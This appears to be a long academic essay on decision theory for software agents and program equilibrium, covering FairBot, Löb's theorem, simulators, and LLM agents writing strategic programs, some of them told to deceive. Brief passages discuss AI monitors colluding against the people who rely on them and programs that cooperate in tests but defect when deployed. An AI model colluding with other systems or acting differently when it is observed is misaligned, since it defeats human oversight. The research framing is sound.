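But McCarthy's notion depends on where a thing is connected, not on how it works inside, so even a thermostat that never switches on the heating "can" switch it on. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, adds a condition on how the system works inside. A system has a modest kind of free will if it works out the consequences of several actions and then performs the one it prefers. An ordinary noughts-and-crosses program does this, but McCarthy says a program that made the same moves by looking up each position in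 a table would have no free will.

The two noughts-and-crosses programs follow the same policy, so this kind of free will depends on how a program chooses its moves. The case for reduction is strongest for the lookup table, because whoever filled it in made every decision in advance. It is weaker for a program that searches, since its designer may not know what move it will make. But even the table's move can be worse than another legal move, and McCarthy's earlier notion is enough to make that comparison.

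### An agent that searches for proofs

In McCarthy's cut, we imagine interfering with the machine from outside. *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, a LessWrong post by cousin_it, describes a program that considers alternatives without any imagined interference. There are two deterministic programs, agent() and world(). The first returns the number of an act, and the second runs the first and returns the resulting payoff. The agent has the complete code of both, so it is uncertain only about what it hasn't yet worked out.

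The agent searches all proofs up to some maximum length for statements of the form "agent() = *A* implies world() = *U*". It then performs the act *A* paired with the highest payoff *U*. In this sense, the agent "could" get *U* if it can prove that some act implies *U*.

In Newcomb's problem, act 1 is taking the opaque box and act 2 is taking both. The world program runs the agent once to fill the opaque box and again to see what the agent takes. The agent easily proves two statements:

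- agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000,000
- agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000

It returns 1 and gets the million.

Here the agent reasons from an impossible assumption. Its code returns 1, so "agent() = 2" is false in the same way as "7 is even", and in standard logic a false statement implies everything. "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000,000,000" is therefore true. If the agent proved this implication, it would return 2 to get the billion. But then the payoff would be 1,000, and the implication would be false. As long as its proof system proves only truths, the agent never finds this proof. The agent can't prove that it never will, because it would have to prove its own system consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that consistent systems of this kind can't do so.

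This protects the agent from overrating an act that it rejects, but not from underrating one. Suppose that act 1 pays 1,000 and act 2 pays 5, and that the agent relies on these two statements:

- agent() = 1 implies world() = 1
- agent() = 2 implies world() = 5

The agent returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are now true, but the first is true only because the agent didn't perform act 1. A proof of such a statement is called spurious. It is valid but gives no useful information about what the act would achieve. One commenter on the post used this example to show that an adviser who assigns high probability only to true statements can still lead an agent to the worse act.

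The agent in the post avoids this trap in simple problems because it keeps searching and also finds the short proof that act 1 yields 1,000. An agent that accepts the first proof it finds for each act may fall into it. Logicians can construct agents that do, using Löb's theorem, a result about statements that follow from their own provability. A common fix is to add a rule that the agent immediately performs any act it proves it won't perform. A consistent agent then never finds such a proof, and if it searches for long enough, there are no spurious proofs either.

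On both McCarthy's account and the proof-searching account, this program has two options in Newcomb's problem, but the accounts differ on the payoff from taking both boxes. On McCarthy's account, we cut the agent's output line when it takes the boxes and send a 2 instead. The opaque box is already full, so the payoff is 1,001,000. The proof-searching agent never considers that payoff, because a change in what agent() returns also changes what the predictor found when it ran agent(). McCarthy's "can" therefore favours taking both boxes, as CDT does, while the provable "could" favours taking one, as functional decision theory (FDT) does. Showing that a program can do otherwise is therefore not enough to determine what it should do.

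FDT depends heavily on impossible suppositions, because applying it means working out what would follow if a decision function had a different output. For a small program, those consequences can be defined as whatever is provable from the supposition, although spurious proofs can lead to wrong answers. For a large trained network, nobody can write out the code of the world around it, let alone search all the relevant proofs. One commenter doubted that the proof search would be feasible even for the toy version of Newcomb's problem.

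### What counts as an option

Decision theorists have to know which acts to compare, so they need an account of options whether or not the world is deterministic. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) sets aside the sense of "can" in which determinism means that people can do only what they do. He contrasts a person falling out of a helicopter, whose beliefs and desires don't affect where he goes, with a walker at a fork, whose path depends on her beliefs and desires. On his account, an agent can do something if some decision would bring it about and the agent would make that decision given suitably different beliefs or desires. By this test, a negotiator that would cooperate if it valued the outcomes differently can cooperate.

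Describing an option is harder. If someone sees a blueberry that, for all she knows, is poisonous, listing "eating a blueberry" as one of her options leaves out the risk that ought to worry her. David Lewis suggested in 1981 that an agent's options are the most specific propositions it can make true at will. But nobody can be sure of being able to raise an arm at will, since the muscles may have just failed.

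Brian Hedden proposed that options are decisions. An agent can decide to raise her arm even if the arm won't move. Hedden also wanted an agent's options to depend only on her state of mind, so that she could always know what they were. Koon (2020) argues in *Options Must Be External* that this is impossible. For any agent, we can imagine another in exactly the same state of mind whom lightning is about to kill. The doomed agent has no time to decide anything, so she has no options. If options depended only on states of mind, nobody would have any. Koon concludes that options depend partly on the outside world and proposes to count combinations of very small movements as options.

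Koon's point applies to software. Two copies of a negotiating program may read identical offers, but if only one has a working network connection, only that one can accept. Knowing which program the designer chose therefore isn't enough to know what the agent can do.

Schwarz's own solution comes from robotics. A robot chooses among basic commands to its motors, and it learns from experience what each command tends to do. The command that usually raises its left arm will press the arm against a wall if one is in the way. The robot's options are the commands, and it can choose one without being certain of anything about the world.

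Schwarz later adds, in *The Mystery of Agency*, that a designer should make the robot treat its commands as having effects but no causes. He gives the example of Jack, who can take a bus to town for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but that is no reason to hire it, because hiring it won't make him rich. A robot in Jack's place wouldn't hire the limousine for that reason if it never reasoned from its choice back to the choice's causes. Schwarz admits that the robot's picture of itself is a fiction, since its commands do have causes. The fiction is useful in Jack's case, but in Newcomb's problem it leads the robot to take both boxes, so a supporter of the policy view would want a different design.

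### Causal decision theory in a deterministic world

CDT evaluates each act by what would happen if the agent performed it. An agent that believes in determinism must therefore suppose, for every act but one, that either the past or the laws of nature were different. Schwarz describes Jocasta, who believes that certain deterministic laws hold. When asked whether they do, she says yes, because she wants to tell the truth. On Lewis's theory of such suppositions, if she had said no, a small violation of those laws would have occurred. The laws would then not have held, and "no" would have been true as well, so this way of evaluating her answers can't explain why "yes" was the right one.

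The same difficulty can cost an agent money. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, tell the story of Simone, who can bet on a claim about the distant past. She is 99% sure that it is true. If she bets, she wins a car worth $10,000 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. But she also knows that if the claim is true, the laws of nature determine that she won't bet. CDT treats the past as fixed and values the bet at

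0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90.

Yet the only way she can bet without breaking the laws of nature is to bet and lose.

A program can be in this position without knowing anything about the distant past. Suppose a program is 99% sure that it is running version 7 of its code, and knows that version 7 refuses all bets. Someone offers it a bet that pays $10,000 if it is version 7 and loses $10 if it isn't. CDT recommends accepting, but every program that accepts loses $10, because version 7 would have refused.

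Sandgren and Williamson propose that an agent ignore any outcome it is certain would break the laws of nature, adjust the remaining probabilities, and then apply CDT. Betting is now worth −$10 to Simone and refusing is worth nothing, so she refuses. In the usual Newcomb problem, where the predictor sometimes errs, no outcome breaks a law, and their theory still recommends taking both boxes. But if the predictor ran the program's exact code and can't have made a mistake, it seems the program should ignore the outcomes in which it takes both boxes and finds the million or takes one box and finds it empty. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. On this reading, even a moderate revision of CDT agrees with FDT about perfectly predicted programs.

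Adam Elga has a more general argument against CDT, which Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, restates in order to answer it. An agent is confident of a deterministic theory *D*. Let *H* be a full description of the past that, according to *D*, leads the agent to raise her hand. She faces two separate problems:

- In the first, raising her hand is a bet that *D* is true, and keeping it down is a bet for the same prize that *D* is false. She should raise it.
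- In the second, she gets a large prize if *H* is true, whatever she does, and a small bonus for keeping her hand down. This is Newcomb's problem in another form, so a causal decision theorist keeps her hand down.

Elga proves that no single set of probabilities justifies both choices. Let *a* be the probability that *D* and *H* are both true, supposing that she raises her hand. Let *d* be the probability that *D* is false and *H* true, and *f* the probability that both are false, supposing that she keeps it down. *D* and *H* can't both be true if she keeps her hand down, and *D* can't be true without *H* if she raises it. The first choice therefore requires *a* > *d* + *f*. The second must be right however small the bonus is, so raising her hand can't make *H* more probable. That requires *a* ≤ *d*, which contradicts the first requirement.

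Fusco replies that the proof assumes the agent brings the same probabilities to both problems. As an agent deliberates and leans toward one act, her evidence about what the laws predicted changes, so her probabilities may differ between the two problems by the time she chooses. Whether or not this reply rescues CDT, neither side denies that the agent has options. They disagree about how to evaluate an act that she may be determined not to perform. A designer who follows CDT has the same difficulty when she compares programs she may be determined not to write.

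### What an agent holding a blackmail letter can do

"Ought implies can" also seems to count against the policy view. Schwarz objected that an agent already facing the threat can no longer choose not to be blackmailed, so the policy view seems to recommend refusing for the sake of an outcome the agent cannot bring about.

A defender can reply that the policy view requires the agent to refuse, not to avoid being blackmailed, and that the agent can refuse in any sense in which it can pay. "Ought implies can" limits which acts can be right, but not the reasons that make them right. For example, someone who borrowed money can't change that fact, but it is still why she ought to repay the loan.

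This reply succeeds against the principle but doesn't defeat Schwarz's objection. He can add that a rational agent ranks its options by what each would still bring about. Causal decision theorists accept this claim and supporters of the policy view deny it, so discussing ability hasn't advanced the dispute.

The reply also works only if the blackmailer can make mistakes. If he never errs, a program that would refuse never receives a letter. If a proof-searching agent assumes that it holds a letter and that the blackmailer is infallible, it can prove that refusing implies a contradiction, and therefore that refusing implies any payoff. It then refuses, which shows that the blackmailer was fallible. Updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids this problem because it ranks policies without assuming that the letter has arrived.

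### What a designer can build

If "ought" implies "can", a designer ought to choose a program only if she is able to build it. Here too, this depends on what "able" means. The best chess program that her computer could run is a string of characters that she could physically type, but she doesn't know which string it is. Schwarz discusses a doctor, Jill, who can choose among three drugs. One would relieve her patient's symptoms without curing him. She knows that one of the other two would cure him and the other would kill him, but not which is which. She can cure him in the sense that she can give him any of the three drugs, but "cure the patient" doesn't usefully describe one of her options, because she doesn't know which drug would do it. "Install the best program" is no more useful to most designers, and a designer who trains a network has even less control.

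These limits are a problem for a policy view that relies on what the designer should have chosen. Suppose a chess program misses a winning move and plays a losing one, although nobody could have built a better program. If the right move is whatever the best buildable program plays, the losing move was right. If the right move is instead the one the best policy prescribes, the winning move was right, but no designer should have chosen a program that would play it, because nobody could have built one. A defender of the view has to give up either the ordinary judgment that the move was a blunder or the claim that the designer's choice determines what the agent should do.

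Other policies are impossible for any designer to implement, however much she knows. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program it might read, whether that program will finish running. A negotiating program therefore can't follow a policy of cooperating with exactly those opponents whose code eventually finishes. Designers whose programs read each other have to find tests that a program can carry out.

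## What designers can achieve by choosing programs that read each other

The simplest test a program can run on another program's code is to compare that code with its own. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each used this test to get two programs to cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea into a general theory called program equilibrium. Later researchers found tests that depend much less on the wording of the code.

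### The game between designers

Take a set of programs that always finish and return an act, whichever program in the set they read. Write P(Q) for the act that program P performs after it reads program Q. If company A submits P and company B submits Q, A gains

*u*(P(Q), Q(P)),

where *u* is A's payoff in the original game, given its own program's act and the other program's act. P and Q are a program equilibrium if, for every program P′ that A could submit instead,

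*u*(P(Q), Q(P)) ≥ *u*(P′(Q), Q(P′)),

and the corresponding condition holds for B. P′ appears twice on the right because it determines what A's program does and is also the text that B's program reads. In the original game, A can change only its own side's act. The players here are the designers, in what Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call a higher-level game.

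In the negotiating game, cooperating always costs a company $1 million and gives the other company $2 million. If A's program cooperates with probability *x* and B's with probability *y*, then, in millions of dollars, A expects 1 + 2*y* − *x* and B expects 1 + 2*x* − *y*.

### Matching the text

Two copies of the exact-match program, which cooperates only with a text identical to its own, meet this condition. (Code can refer to its own text through a technique called quining.) If A submits any other text, *y* is 0 and A gains 1 − *x*, which is at most 1, instead of 2. The same holds for B.

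If one engineer renames a variable or adds a comment, both programs defect, even though the computer ignores comments and both engineers wanted cooperation. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, who studies program games at Carnegie Mellon University, says an extra space would be enough. Writing "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" would have the same effect.

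Companies can avoid the problem by agreeing on a text beforehand, but engineers who write complicated programs independently, perhaps years apart, won't produce the same text by chance. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, consider giving the program a list of acceptable texts, but somebody would then have to work out in advance which programs to trust. The paper compares a world of exact-match programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

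### Finding a proof

Barasz and colleagues prefer a program they call FairBot. It looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects if it doesn't. As long as its proof system proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. So no company can gain 3 against FairBot. The most a company can gain is 2, by submitting a program that FairBot can prove will cooperate.

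When FairBot meets FairBot, the two programs cooperate, though this is harder to see. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so it seems that both will fail to find a proof and defect. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first. Vladimir Slepnev proved that the programs cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

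Löb's theorem applies to formal systems such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It states that if such a system proves "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it also proves S. Let C be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. Such a system can prove from FairBot's code that if there is a proof of C, then C is true, because FairBot would find the proof and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of C, so FairBot finds it and cooperates.

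The theorem's proof works as follows in this case. The notation □S means "there is a proof of S". A standard construction in logic produces a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "□Ψ implies C". In words, Ψ means that if Ψ itself has a proof, FairBot cooperates.

1. Suppose there is a proof of Ψ. Then there is also a proof that Ψ has a proof. Since Ψ says that its having a proof implies C, we can combine the two into a proof of C. So □Ψ implies □C.
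2. FairBot's code guarantees that □C implies C. So □Ψ implies C.
3. That is exactly what Ψ says, so we have proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, □Ψ is true, and by step 2, C is true.

The formal system can carry out all of these steps itself, so it proves C.

The two programs don't need to share any text. Let X be the statement that A's version of FairBot cooperates with B's, and Y the statement that B's cooperates with A's. The code guarantees that □Y implies X and that □X implies Y. A proof of "X and Y" yields a proof of each, so □(X and Y) implies "X and Y". Löb's theorem then proves "X and Y", so both programs cooperate. The argument still works if the engineers used different programming languages, or even somewhat different proof systems.

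No real program can search through infinitely many proofs. Critch therefore studies a FairBot that checks only proofs of up to *k* characters and then gives up. Let p(*k*) be the statement that this program cooperates with itself. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs:

- Suppose the system proves that, for every *k*, a proof of p(*k*) with at most f(*k*) characters would make p(*k*) true.
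- Suppose also that f(*k*) grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of *k*.
- Then there is some threshold above which p(*k*) is true for every *k*.

The logarithm comes in because one general proof covers all large values of *k*. Applying it to a particular value mainly requires writing that number down, and a limit of a million characters takes only seven digits. The limit grows much faster than the proof, so a program with a high enough limit finds the proof and cooperates.

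Barasz and colleagues consider it a flaw that FairBot cooperates even with a program that would cooperate with anybody, since its company then gains 2 when defecting would have gained it 3. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators. To prove that FairBot would defect against a defector, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's proof search would fail, which requires assuming that FairBot's proof system is consistent. PrudentBot therefore does this part of its search in a stronger system that includes the assumption.

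A designer can't write a program that does best against every opponent, because for any program, somebody could write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others.

Proof search is also slow. If a program tries proofs in alphabetical order, the time it takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that the program could try promising proofs first, and would finish in a fraction of a second if the right one were at the top of the list. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) raises the more serious difficulty that if the other program is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what it will do.

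### Running the other program

A program can also find out what another will do by running it. But if A's program runs B's, and B's runs A's, neither finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that has a small probability *e* of cooperating without looking at the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program, gives that program its own code to read, and copies what it does. This makes it behave much like tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

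When two of these simulators meet, A's program may run B's, which may run A's again, and so on. Each run has a probability *e* of cooperating without running the other program, so the chain eventually ends in cooperation. Each earlier run copies the result of the run it started, so both programs cooperate. A chain contains 1/*e* runs on average, or 20 if *e* is 5%.

Suppose A submits a simulator and B submits a program that always defects. A's program cooperates with probability *e* and otherwise copies the defection. B therefore gains

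3*e* + 1 × (1 − *e*) = 1 + 2*e*.

B would have gained 2 by submitting another simulator, so always defecting brings no advantage as long as *e* is at most 1/2.

B can't do better with a program that cooperates only some of the time. If it cooperates with probability *y*, the simulator cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*y*, and B gains

1 + 2(*e* + (1 − *e*)*y*) − *y* = 1 + 2*e* + (1 − 2*e*)*y*.

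When *e* is below 1/2, this rises with *y* and reaches 2 when B's program always cooperates. B's program also can't cooperate in the simulation and defect in the actual game, because it reads the same code both times and can't tell the two apart. Two simulators are therefore a program equilibrium whenever *e* is above 0 and no more than 1/2. A designer who lowers *e* raises her company's gain against a defector, which is 1 − *e*, but also makes the chains longer.

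With three players, the number of simulations can grow without limit when *e* is below 1/2. A program that simulates two opponents starts 2 − 2*e* new runs on average, and each of those starts as many again. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving every program the same random numbers, which determine how deep the simulations go.

### How many outcomes are equilibria

In game theory, a folk theorem shows that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Tennenholtz proved one for program games. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players could get them by each choosing acts at random, independently of one another. They are individually rational if no player gets less than its minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds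 as well as it can.

In the negotiating game, B can hold A's payoff down to 1 by always defecting, but no lower, because A can defect too. The payoffs must therefore satisfy 1 + 2*y* − *x* ≥ 1 and 1 + 2*x* − *y* ≥ 1, so each program must cooperate at least half as often as the other. The table gives some of the equilibria, with gains in millions of dollars.

| A's program cooperates | B's program cooperates | A gains | B gains |
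| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | Always | 2 | 2 |
| Always | Half the time | 1 | 2.5 |
| Half the time | Always | 2.5 | 1 |
| One time in five | One time in five | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Never | Never | 1 | 1 |

The companies can bring about the lopsided outcome that favours B by both submitting the same program text. It makes A's side cooperate and B's side toss a coin to decide whether to cooperate, but makes each side defect if the other's text is different. A gains no more than it would from mutual defection, but it has no reason to deviate, because B's program would then defect and A would still gain at most 1.

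The theorem therefore doesn't determine which program designers should submit. Each company would prefer the bargain in which its own program tosses the coin, and if they submit programs written for different bargains, both programs defect. FairBot doesn't remove this difficulty in more complicated games. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like it turn other games into bargaining problems without providing a way to settle them.

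### Which cooperative programs work together

Designers who all want cooperation may choose different ways of getting it. The table shows what each company gains when their programs meet, with the row company's gain listed first. FairBot's limit on proof length is high enough for it to find the proofs it needs.

| | Exact match | FairBot | Simulator | Always cooperates | Always defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
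| **Exact match** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1 + 2*e*, 1 − *e* | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Simulator** | 1 − *e*, 1 + 2*e* | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1 − *e*, 1 + 2*e* |

FairBot and the simulator work in very different ways, but Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proves that they cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the simulator will cooperate with it. The simulator then cooperates too, since it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. So if there is a proof that the simulator cooperates, it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Oesterheld shows that both programs also cooperate with a third program, which looks for a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's.

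The original PrudentBot defects against the simulator. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector, but the simulator cooperates with defectors with probability *e*. Oesterheld's version accepts a proof that the other program would defect with at least a set probability. If the designer sets this probability no higher than 1 − *e*, PrudentBot and the simulator cooperate.

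A program can sound friendlier than FairBot and do much worse. Critch and colleagues describe CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. It never defects against a program that cooperates with it. But a proof that CUPOD defects against itself would make it defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Two CUPODs therefore both defect if their search limits are high enough to find the proof, and both cooperate if the limits are too low.

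Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot would defect against CUPOD and that CUPOD would cooperate, but they couldn't prove it. Duclaux and colleagues have now proved it for a particular proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code produces CUPOD, and in their system the same swap turns any proof into another proof of equal length. The two programs must therefore do opposite things when they meet. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot must be the one that defects, so its company gains 3 and CUPOD's gains nothing.

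Researchers call FairBot and the simulator "robust" because small changes to the code don't stop them from cooperating. Oesterheld told Filan that nobody has defined the term formally. For instance, it isn't obvious how severely a program should treat another that cooperates 95% of the time.

### Programs that language models write

Engineers don't have to write these programs by hand. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested whether language models could understand and write them. In its first experiment, the models read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6% correct. It still got 84.2% right when random strings replaced the names in the code, so it wasn't just recognising well-known strategies by name.

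In the second experiment, agents using the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each run had ten stages. At every stage, both agents submitted a program, and the two programs could read each other's code while they played ten rounds. Each agent could study the other's code and the results before writing its next program. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive when it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

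Agents of every type generally earned most against the cooperative ones, and the deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. The researchers then simulated evolution, in which types that earned more than average became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

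The programs inspected each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and more like tit for tat, which doesn't need to read code because it can punish a defection in the next round. So although the experiment shows that language models can write and respond to strategic code, it is weak evidence that they would reach a program equilibrium in a game played only once.

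Duclaux and colleagues studied the single game and wrote out the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. The researchers then determined the outcome for every pair of programs in a set of eight, which included FairBot, CUPOD, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. The outcomes for two pairs depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be, so the researchers assumed one answer and later repeated the analysis with the other.

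With payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, there are three groups of equilibria. The programs always cooperate in one group, always defect in another, and both cooperate with probability 11/18 in the third. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses FairBot with probability at least 1/9. The researchers also simulated populations in which successful programs spread. Every population they sampled ended in full cooperation under one answer to the unsolved problem, and 95.9% did under the other. This gives some reason to expect full cooperation rather than the other outcomes, but only where designers can see which programs are succeeding and switch to them. It doesn't apply to two companies that submit programs once, without knowing what the other will submit.

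### When programs know only part of each other

Few companies would show a rival their complete code. Duclaux and colleagues therefore varied how much information the programs had about their opponents. Each program received a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing, instead of the opponent's code. It added up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperated if the total reached a set level, which the researchers call its caution. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

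Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With caution at 0.8 and information based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, the threshold was only 0.14, or 0.07 when the information was based on the code's structure instead. With caution at 1, cooperation required exact information about the other program. Whether there is a single threshold depends on the assumed answer about proof lengths, but high transparency led to full cooperation on either answer.

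More information helps only if it is tied to what the program will do. Suppose each company can always swap its program for another that looks the same to the other side but performs any act the company likes. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, if the companies don't randomise, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which in the negotiating game means mutual defection. For example, if B can only try out A's program on test cases, and the program can tell a test from a real negotiation, A will submit one that cooperates in tests and defects in the real negotiation. The same would happen if A could publish one program and secretly run another.

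Companies that want to cooperate therefore have reason to make their programs easy to inspect and hard to swap. Whether other people should welcome this depends on what the cooperation is for. Duclaux and colleagues worry mainly about AI systems meant to check one another's work, where cooperation would be collusion against the people who rely on the systems.

### What the running program ought to do

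Critch imagines two FairBots, one A's and one B's, running on separate computers in separate rooms and about to print their answers at the same moment. A's program has found its proof and is going to cooperate. The argument for defecting is that B would gain 3 instead of 2 if B's program printed "defect", since nothing it prints can affect the other room. Cooperating is still dominated in the original game. Critch replies that this argument is misplaced because no program can gain 3 against FairBot, so B's program can't treat its answer as independent of A's.

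Critch is right about what programs can achieve, but causal decision theorists can accept this as a fact about which code a designer could submit, not about the program's act. If we cut the output line of B's program, as McCarthy proposed, and send "defect" in place of its answer, A's program still cooperates and B gains 3.

The equilibrium doesn't settle this dispute. It is defined by holding the other designer's text fixed and comparing the results of submitting different code, which is the comparison a designer following CDT would make. Two companies run entirely by causal decision theorists could submit FairBots and gain 2 each. Their programs needn't implement any theory of rational choice either. Filan notes that the exact-match program doesn't calculate expected utility. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their results imply that rational agents will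 cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, partly because the programs exchange code with perfect reliability.

To conclude that B's program ought to cooperate when it runs, we must also assume that if a designer was right to choose a program, what that program does when it runs as intended is right too.

Supporters of the policy view accept this premise, or something close to it. FDT also gives a reason for it in this case. A's program cooperated because of what it proved about B's, so if we suppose that B's decision function has a different output, we must also suppose that A's program found no such proof. But the premise and the game together don't determine what the programs should do. Two designers who submit unconditional defectors are also in equilibrium. Each was right to choose that program, given what the other submitted, so the premise makes defecting right as well. To say that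 the programs should have cooperated, a supporter of the policy view needs a further argument about which equilibrium the designers should have aimed for.

On the two-question view, the premise is false. B's designer was right to submit FairBot, but FairBot acts irrationally by CDT's standard when it passes up the extra $1 million.

Someone who holds the designers-only view will say that the premise doesn't apply to morality, because nothing the program does is morally right or wrong. The moral question is whether the designers may submit programs that cooperate, and the answer depends on who else is affected. For example, two companies whose programs reach fair terms may have done nothing wrong, but someone who deploys two AI monitors that cover for each other has probably acted wrongly.

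The simulator is a more awkward case for anyone who thinks that CDT always condemns the cooperative act. Suppose B has submitted a simulator, and A's program is an agent that decides afresh each time it runs. It runs once in the game itself. With probability 1 − *e*, it also runs inside B's program, where it reads the same code and can't tell that it is in a simulation. If it is in the game, cooperating costs A 1. If it is inside B's program, cooperating causes B's program to cooperate, and A gains 2. The expected number of runs is 2 − *e*, so if the agent gives each run equal weight, the probability that it is inside B's program is (1 − *e*)/(2 − *e*). Cooperating is then better than defecting by

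(2(1 − *e*) − 1)/(2 − *e*) = (1 − 2*e*)/(2 − *e*),

which is positive whenever *e* is below 1/2. The designer's calculation gave the same limit. If the agent cares about A's actual gains whichever run it is in, CDT itself therefore recommends cooperating, and no extra premise about designers is needed. The argument doesn't carry over to FairBot, which never runs the other program but only proves things about it, so that nothing the other program does when it runs can affect what FairBot does.

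## Cooperation between copies of one program

Copies of a program, meaning running instances of the same code or weights, can also match each other's behaviour without reading or running each other. Suppose companies A and B use the same deterministic negotiating program, and neither can see what the other is running. If both copies receive the same input and A's copy cooperates, B's copy will too, even though they don't communicate. People disagree about whether this gives A's copy a reason to cooperate, and the answer depends partly on who deployed the copies.

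### How both sides come to run the same program

Suppose one designer supplies the program for both sides, and the program can't tell which side it is on. If it cooperates with probability *x*, each company's expected gain is 1 + *x* million dollars, so she should make it always cooperate. CDT, EDT and FDT agree, because her one choice determines how both copies act.

Even a designer who cared only about company A would choose this program. But if the program could tell which company it worked for, she would make it defect when working for A and cooperate when working for B, and A would gain 3. So the best policy makes both copies cooperate only if the program can't act differently for the two companies, or if the designer wants both companies to do well.

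Conitzer describes two self-driving cars of the same make that meet on the road. Driving aggressively is better for a car's owner whatever the other car does, but both owners do better if both cars drive defensively than if both drive aggressively. The manufacturer can get the better result by writing a defensive algorithm. Conitzer is also somewhat drawn to the claim that each car should drive defensively even from a selfish point of view, because the other car runs the same algorithm and is sure to do the same. The manufacturer can choose the defensive algorithm without accepting that claim.

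Now suppose that A and B have separate designers, who can each install a program that cooperates or one that defects. Both happen to choose the cooperator. The two programs are identical, but A's designer would have gained 3 instead of 2 by choosing the defector, since B's designer would still have chosen the cooperator. The designers are playing the original Prisoner's Dilemma. If they think alike, A's designer might treat her own choice as evidence of what B's will choose, but CDT and EDT disagree about whether she should. Exact-match programs avoid the problem only because they read each other's code.

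If the programs are only similar, changing A's program doesn't change B's. A's designer may be able to guess from her own program how B's will behave, but she can't choose a policy for both. The single designer's problem was easy because she controlled both programs, and no one has that control when the programs are only similar or when two designers' choices happen to match.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

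In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic programs that play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the negotiating game. Each knows that the other is identical. A CDT agent treats its copy's act as fixed, so it values defecting 1 higher than cooperating, as it would against any opponent, and defects. An EDT agent expects its copy to do whatever it does, so it values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 1. An FDT or UDT agent assigns the same values, but because one algorithm determines both acts, so both programs cooperate if it outputs "cooperate". Two copies therefore gain 1 each if they follow CDT, and 2 each if they follow EDT, FDT or UDT.

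The copy doesn't have to be perfect. Let *q* be the probability that the other program does the same thing as the agent, whatever the agent does.

| Agent's act | Other matches (probability *q*) | Other doesn't match (1 − *q*) | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 2*q* |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 3 − 2*q* |

An EDT agent cooperates when 2*q* is greater than 3 − 2*q*, that is, when *q* is greater than 3/4. Against a program that matches it 80% of the time, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. At 70% the figures are reversed. A CDT agent defects at every value of *q*, including 1.

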